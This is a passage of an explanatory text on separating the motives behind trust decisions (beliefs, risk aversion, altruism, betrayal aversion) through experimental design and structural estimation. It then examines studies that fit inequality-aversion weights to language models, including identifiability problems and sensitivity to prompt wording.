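The agent with a weight of 0.1 and a belief of 0.5 is just as kind as the one with a belief of 0.2, but its kindness doesn't explain its trust, because a selfish agent with the same belief would also trust. For the kindest agent, either kindness or belief is enough to produce trust, so removing one at a time makes both look irrelevant.

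Adding causes instead of removing them gives different answers again. A selfish agent that expects no return keeps its money, and it still does if we add only the altruism of 0.1 or only the belief of 0.2. Each cause therefore explains none of the trust when added alone, although it explained all of it when removed. The Shapley value averages over every order of adding the causes and assigns half of the trust to each. These shares add up to 100%, but altruism's half share doesn't show that all of the trust disappears without altruism.

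Percentages for whole groups have the same problem. Suppose everyone in a group has an altruism of 0.1 and their beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then 87% of them trust, and 71% would trust without the altruism, a difference of 16 percentage points. If the beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, the difference is 53 points, and if they are all above 0.3, it is zero. Two models that differ only in their beliefs could therefore seem to differ in how much altruism contributes to their trust.

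### Removing components by design

Engelmann, Friedrichsen and coauthors designed an experiment to address this problem. Engelmann's registration of the experiment, *Decomposing Trust* (2019), describes a plan for 200 people to play a two-option trust game, first as trustee and then as trustor. They would then make similar choices in which a draw from an urn replaced the trustee's decision. One urn would match the mix of decisions that the other participants had made as trustees, and a computer would fill a second urn at random. Participants would choose separately for every possible mix, so their expectations would no longer affect their choices.

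| Decision | Belief | Risk attitude | Regard for the other's payoff | Betrayal aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Urn of real decisions, affecting the person who made the one drawn | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random urn, affecting another person | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random urn, affecting nobody else | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sure payment of the average result of trusting | No | No | Yes | No |

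In another version, the real decisions in the urn affected someone other than the person who had made them. Losing money still depended on a human choice, but the person who gained from the loss hadn't made that choice.

The sure payment can distinguish between two agents from the worked example that both have a threshold of 3/7. One is selfish with a risk aversion of 2. The other is risk-neutral but, when its partner earns more, subtracts an eighth of the difference from its own payoff. If 40% of trustees are honest, trusting pays an average of 10.8 to the trustor and 19.2 to the partner. If these amounts are offered for certain, the selfish agent accepts because 10.8 is more than 10. The other agent refuses because it values the offer at only 10.8 − 8.4/8, or 9.75.

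*Decomposing Trust* (Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues, 2023) reports that beliefs are a key driver of trust and that the other components matter only when people are sufficiently optimistic about their partner. The threshold formula suggests why. A risk aversion of 2 raises the threshold from 0.29 to 0.43, so it changes the choice only of agents whose belief lies between those values. An agent that expects 10% of partners to be honest keeps its money whether or not it is risk-averse. The same applies to betrayal aversion and a dislike of falling behind.

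Engelmann and colleagues argue that this design has advantages over measuring each component in a separate task and controlling for it in a regression. Besides the measurement error discussed earlier, a regression can have **omitted-variable bias**. For example, it may attribute some of the effect of unmeasured betrayal aversion to beliefs. The urn experiment lets the researcher remove betrayal aversion from a person's decision without measuring it. A regression that only adds up its terms also assumes that caution reduces trust equally at every level of optimism, which contradicts the main finding.

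Random mistakes still affect the comparison. *Should we trust measures of trust?* (Cloléry, Hollard and colleagues, 2022) found up to 15% noise in trust-game measures. If people choose at random 10% of the time in every version, a true difference of 30 percentage points between two versions shrinks to 27, which is tolerable. But about one in ten of the people who would otherwise make the same choice in both versions will appear to switch, so the design is better at explaining a group's behavior than at classifying individuals.

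### One formula for every task

**Structural estimation** combines the tasks more directly. The researcher writes a formula for how an agent chooses, with unknown numbers for the agent's motives and beliefs, and finds the numbers that make the agent's observed choices most probable.

The formula can start with the inequality model that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999. If the agent gets *x* and its partner gets *y*, the outcome is worth

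*V* = *x* − *α* max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* max(*x* − *y*, 0),

where *α* is the weight on being behind and *β* the weight on being ahead. Applying the earlier utility function to *V* adds risk aversion *r*. If the agent believes that its partner is honest with probability *q*, trusting is worth

*q* × *u*(*V* if honored) + (1 − *q*) × *u*(*V* if betrayed).

Let *C* be the sure, equal payoff that the agent values as much as this bet. Keeping pays 10, so an agent that never made mistakes would trust whenever *C* was above 10. To allow for mistakes, the researcher adds a noise term *λ*:

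probability of trusting = 1/(1 + e^(−(*C* − 10)/*λ*)).

For example, if an agent has *r* = 1, *α* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.6, betrayal is worth 8 − 0.1 × 14 = 6.6 to it, and *C* is 10.8. The agent trusts 69% of the time with *λ* = 1 and 98% of the time with *λ* = 0.2.

Trust decisions alone can't determine all five numbers, so each needs a task that responds to it:

- Gambles with known odds and no partner determine *r*.
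- Sure divisions that leave the agent behind determine *α*.
- Dictator games determine *β*, if the multiplier varies.
- Questions or side bets about the partner determine *q*.
- Repetitions of the same choice determine *λ*.

The multiplier has to vary because a single dictator game reveals little about *β*. Giving up one dollar that reaches the partner as *m* dollars narrows the gap by 1 + *m*. An agent that is ahead should therefore give until payoffs are equal if *β* is above 1/(1 + *m*), and otherwise give nothing. An ordinary dictator game, where *m* = 1, shows only whether *β* is above 0.5, and tripling the gift shows whether it is above 0.25.

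Experiments have often used too few payoffs to estimate all the components together. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) describes a cycle in which narrow sets of payoffs couldn't distinguish richer formulas, so researchers kept designing payoffs for the simple ones. In its analysis, removing altruism from the best formula worsened the fit by about 442 points, and combining reactions to being behind and being ahead into one motive worsened it by about 233.

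### Separating fairness from fear of refusal

The Dutch study of the ultimatum game shows how this works with people. Bellemare and colleagues used a similar formula in which the dislike of inequality could grow faster or slower than the inequality itself. Proposers could not split the 10 euros equally.

The study also had 335 responders, who said whether they would accept each of the eight possible offers. Responders face no uncertainty, so their dislike of inequality can be estimated from their answers without accounting for beliefs. About 43% refused both very small offers and offers that were very generous to them. Proposers' choices also depend on their beliefs, which the study took from their stated forecasts.

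A rival version assumed that proposers knew the real acceptance rates. It predicted that 67.1% of people in a dictator game would give nothing and that almost nobody would give €4.50, which was the most common gift. These predictions probably failed because real acceptance rates rose from 5% for the lowest offer to over 90% near an equal split, so even a selfish proposer who knew them would offer close to half. Self-interest could then explain fair offers, which made people seem far more selfish than they were.

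The version with stated beliefs predicted mostly fair ultimatum offers from every group it simulated, but for different reasons. Young, highly educated men made them largely because they expected low offers to be rejected, while older, less educated men made them because they disliked inequality.

Bellemare and colleagues left out risk aversion because they did not expect to estimate it accurately. This could lead them to overestimate how much proposers care about fairness. Suppose a selfish proposer believes that an offer of €3 has a 75% chance of acceptance and an offer of €4.50 has a 90% chance. The lower offer earns more on average, €5.25 against €4.95, but a proposer with a risk aversion of 0.5 prefers the higher one. A model without risk aversion would attribute that choice to a dislike of inequality. Their model predicted too many dictator gifts of €5.50 and too few of €4.50, which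 is consistent with counting some caution as fairness, but the error was modest.

### Fitted preferences of language models

Researchers have begun to fit such formulas to language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) estimated risk aversion and found it positive and statistically significant in every model tested, though its size varied considerably.

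*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, is the most detailed attempt to estimate social preferences. It tested ten openly available models, including Mistral Small, Phi 4, OLMo 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 4. Each model proposed how to divide a pot of money. If the other player rejected the offer, the model kept the whole pot, so a selfish player should offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, and the size of the pot made no meaningful difference.

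Cook and colleagues then fitted the two inequality weights and a noise term. They report the weights as logarithms. The table gives them as ordinary numbers for six of the models. The values for humans come from an analysis of many earlier experiments.

| | Weight on being ahead | Weight on being behind |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.0 | 1.9 |
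| Mistral v0.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| People | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Cook and colleagues swap Fehr and Schmidt's two symbols, so the two human values may be in the wrong columns, but the values are too similar for this to matter much. They conclude that nearly all the models show considerably more aversion to inequality than people do.

The data support only part of that conclusion. In an ordinary division, every weight on being ahead above 0.5 predicts the same best offer, half. Above 0.5, the estimate therefore depends on how tightly the offers cluster around half, which also depends on the noise. Under the paper's formula, the probability of each offer depends on only two quantities, (2*β* − 1)/*λ* and (2*α* + 1)/*λ*, where *β* is again the weight on being ahead, so the offers can't determine *α*, *β* and *λ* separately.

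For Mistral v0.3, weights of 1.8 and 1.7 with a noise of 0.34 predict exactly the same offers as weights of 1.16 and 0.58 with a noise of 0.17. The weight on being ahead could be as low as 0.80. That is still above the human average, so the direction of the comparison holds for this model, but the size of the difference is unknown. Varying the multiplier would have resolved this ambiguity.

The models may also have misunderstood the game. Phi 4 justified one offer by writing that offers of 40–50% "are commonly accepted", although it would have kept the whole pot if the offer had been rejected. Gemma 3, which always offered nothing, wrote that it was betting on the other player accepting. Both explanations suit the ultimatum game, where rejection leaves both players with nothing. If Phi 4 acted on that reasoning, some of its estimated dislike of inequality reflects its beliefs about which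 offers would be refused.

A similar problem affects *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), which estimated a weight of about 0.54 on being ahead for a Gemma model in the ultimatum game. That weight predicts an even split in a dictator game, but Gemma 3 gave nothing when another study tested it in that game. The two studies may have used different versions of Gemma, but a selfish player that fears rejection would also make generous offers in the ultimatum game and give nothing in the dictator game.

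### When the weights change with the wording

Cook and colleagues also disguised the division as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount on a holding of euros and dollars, and receives the full value if the buyer refuses. The best choice for a selfish player is again to offer nothing. Offers generally moved toward zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to zero in every case. The models' reasoning suggests that the disguise worked partly because it made them less likely to draw on the academic literature on these games.

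Smaller changes to the prompt also affected the offers. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving about 1% of the pot when it was advising the player making the offer. It offered about 16% when the prompt addressed it directly as that player, and about 44% when the prompt described the game in the third person and then assigned it the same role.

Part of the shift in the currency trade may be reasonable, since giving a financial institution a discount is not very kind, and people too are less generous toward distant or anonymous recipients. But the weights now describe only how the model behaves with a certain kind of prompt, and an average over a division game and a currency trade might describe its behavior in neither. The researcher should therefore fit the weights separately on several social wordings and several market wordings, and check whether each set predicts the model's choices under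 a new wording of the same kind.

Estimates can also fail to carry over between types of task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared two ways of measuring the same preferences in Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The first used 15 questionnaires and simple choice tasks of the kind economists use with people. The second used three games in which the models made repeated choices about a public good, a collective risk and a shared resource. The prompt included the partner's rule, so the models didn't have to guess what the partner would do.

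All three models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own in the choice tasks but gave it almost no weight in the games. Abels and colleagues used the weights from the choice tasks to predict the models' choices in the last round of each game, when planning ahead no longer matters. In every game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. A researcher who used altruism measured in a dictator game to interpret a public goods game could therefore be badly wrong.

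Abels and colleagues estimated a model's preferences together with several kinds of error, such as shortsighted planning, repeating the previous action and choosing at random. Without refitting, these estimates usually predicted the model's choices in a new game at least as accurately as the assumption that it followed its instructions perfectly.

However, this comparison averaged over 23 personas whose instructions stated what to value and stayed the same from game to game. It is weaker evidence that a model without a persona has stable preferences. Even models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

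The formula also treated being ahead and being behind as equally bad. Without a persona, all three models had inequality weights near zero, but a model that disliked being behind and enjoyed being ahead could produce the same result. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate preferences from errors, and that they tested only one wording of each game.

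### A set of tests for one model

One experiment can combine the earlier methods and extend the three games that Bohnet and colleagues used. The experimenter asks each question in a new conversation and runs the whole set in ten wordings.

| Task | What the researcher varies | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts that vanish and gambles that can't win | – | Whether the model weighs payoffs at all |
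| Individual gamble | Chance of winning, payoffs | Risk aversion |
| Dictator game | Multiplier | Weight on being ahead |
| Sure divisions with the partner ahead | The model's own payoff | Weight on being behind |
| Risky dictator game | Chance of the good outcome | Whether these motives combine as the formula predicts |
| Trust game with stated odds | Chance of honesty | Betrayal aversion |
| Trust game without odds, and separate questions about the partner | Payoffs | Belief, and whether the model acts on it |

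Suppose a model starts accepting the individual gamble at a 35% chance of winning, which implies a risk aversion of 1. It accepts a sure division that gives its partner 22 points only if it gets at least 11.1 points itself, which implies a weight of 0.1 on being behind. The formula then predicts a threshold of 0.51 in the risky dictator game. On its own, risk aversion would raise the threshold from 0.29 by 0.07, and the dislike of being behind would raise it by 0.12. Adding these effects to 0.29 gives 0.47, which is too low because each motive increases the effect of the other.

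If the model's actual threshold in the risky dictator game is about 0.51, the formula's first prediction is correct. If its threshold is then 0.60 in a trust game with stated odds, the model acts as if it lost another 1.2 points when betrayed.

The last step is the trust game in which the model isn't told the odds. If the model's stated belief is that 64% of partners are honest, the earlier estimates imply that it should start to trust once honored trust pays each player about 14. If it starts only at 18, it is acting as if only 51% were honest, either because it doesn't use its stated belief or because unknown odds make it less willing to trust. The researcher should ask for the belief again at each payoff, since a higher payoff gives partners more reason to be honest.

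Estimating all the numbers at once is better than fixing them one by one, because uncertainty about one affects the others. If the researcher offers the gamble in steps of five percentage points and the model switches between 35% and 40%, its risk aversion could be from about 0.9 to 1.6. A joint estimate includes that uncertainty in the estimate of betrayal aversion and shows where finer steps or a second gamble would help most.

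### Predicting games the model hasn't played

A formula with this many adjustable numbers can fit many patterns after the fact. The strictest check is to fix their values, write down predictions for games with new odds, stakes and partners, and only then run those games. Rival explanations should lead to different predictions for the games chosen.

The table shows four explanations for a threshold of about 0.5 in the risky dictator game and the thresholds each predicts elsewhere. The fixed rule is to accept any bet involving a partner if the odds are at least even.

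| Situation | *r* = 1, weight of 0.1 on being behind | Caution only (*r* = 3) | Dislike of being behind only (0.22) | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original risky dictator game | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Individual gamble | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.29 | – |
| Bad outcome now pays (5, 25) | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 100 points added to every payoff | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the model accepts the individual gamble at 35% and above, that rules out the two explanations with a single motive. Only the new payoffs can rule out the fixed rule, because a model could have one habit for gambles and another for games with a partner. Adding 100 points to every payoff also tests the assumed form of caution, since an agent with constant absolute risk aversion would keep its threshold of about 0.5.

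The researcher can also test whether the partner's identity affects the model's choices. The formula contains only payoffs and probabilities, so with the same stated odds it predicts the same choices whether the partner is a stranger, a company or another copy of the model. If the model's threshold is 0.60 with a stranger and 0.45 with its own copy, the formula needs a term for who the partner is. The researcher can estimate that term in the trust game and check whether it predicts the model's choices with the same partners in a stag hunt.

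The predictions should also be compared with a demanding baseline. Random guesses are easy to beat, and so is the assumption of perfect selfishness if the model is usually generous. A better baseline predicts that the model will do in each new game whatever it did most often in the old ones. No formula can beat this baseline if the model always cooperates. If the fitted formula does beat it in most of the ten wordings, the fitted numbers describe how the model responds to incentives. If the formula beats it only in the wordings used for fitting, the numbers reflect those particular prompts instead.
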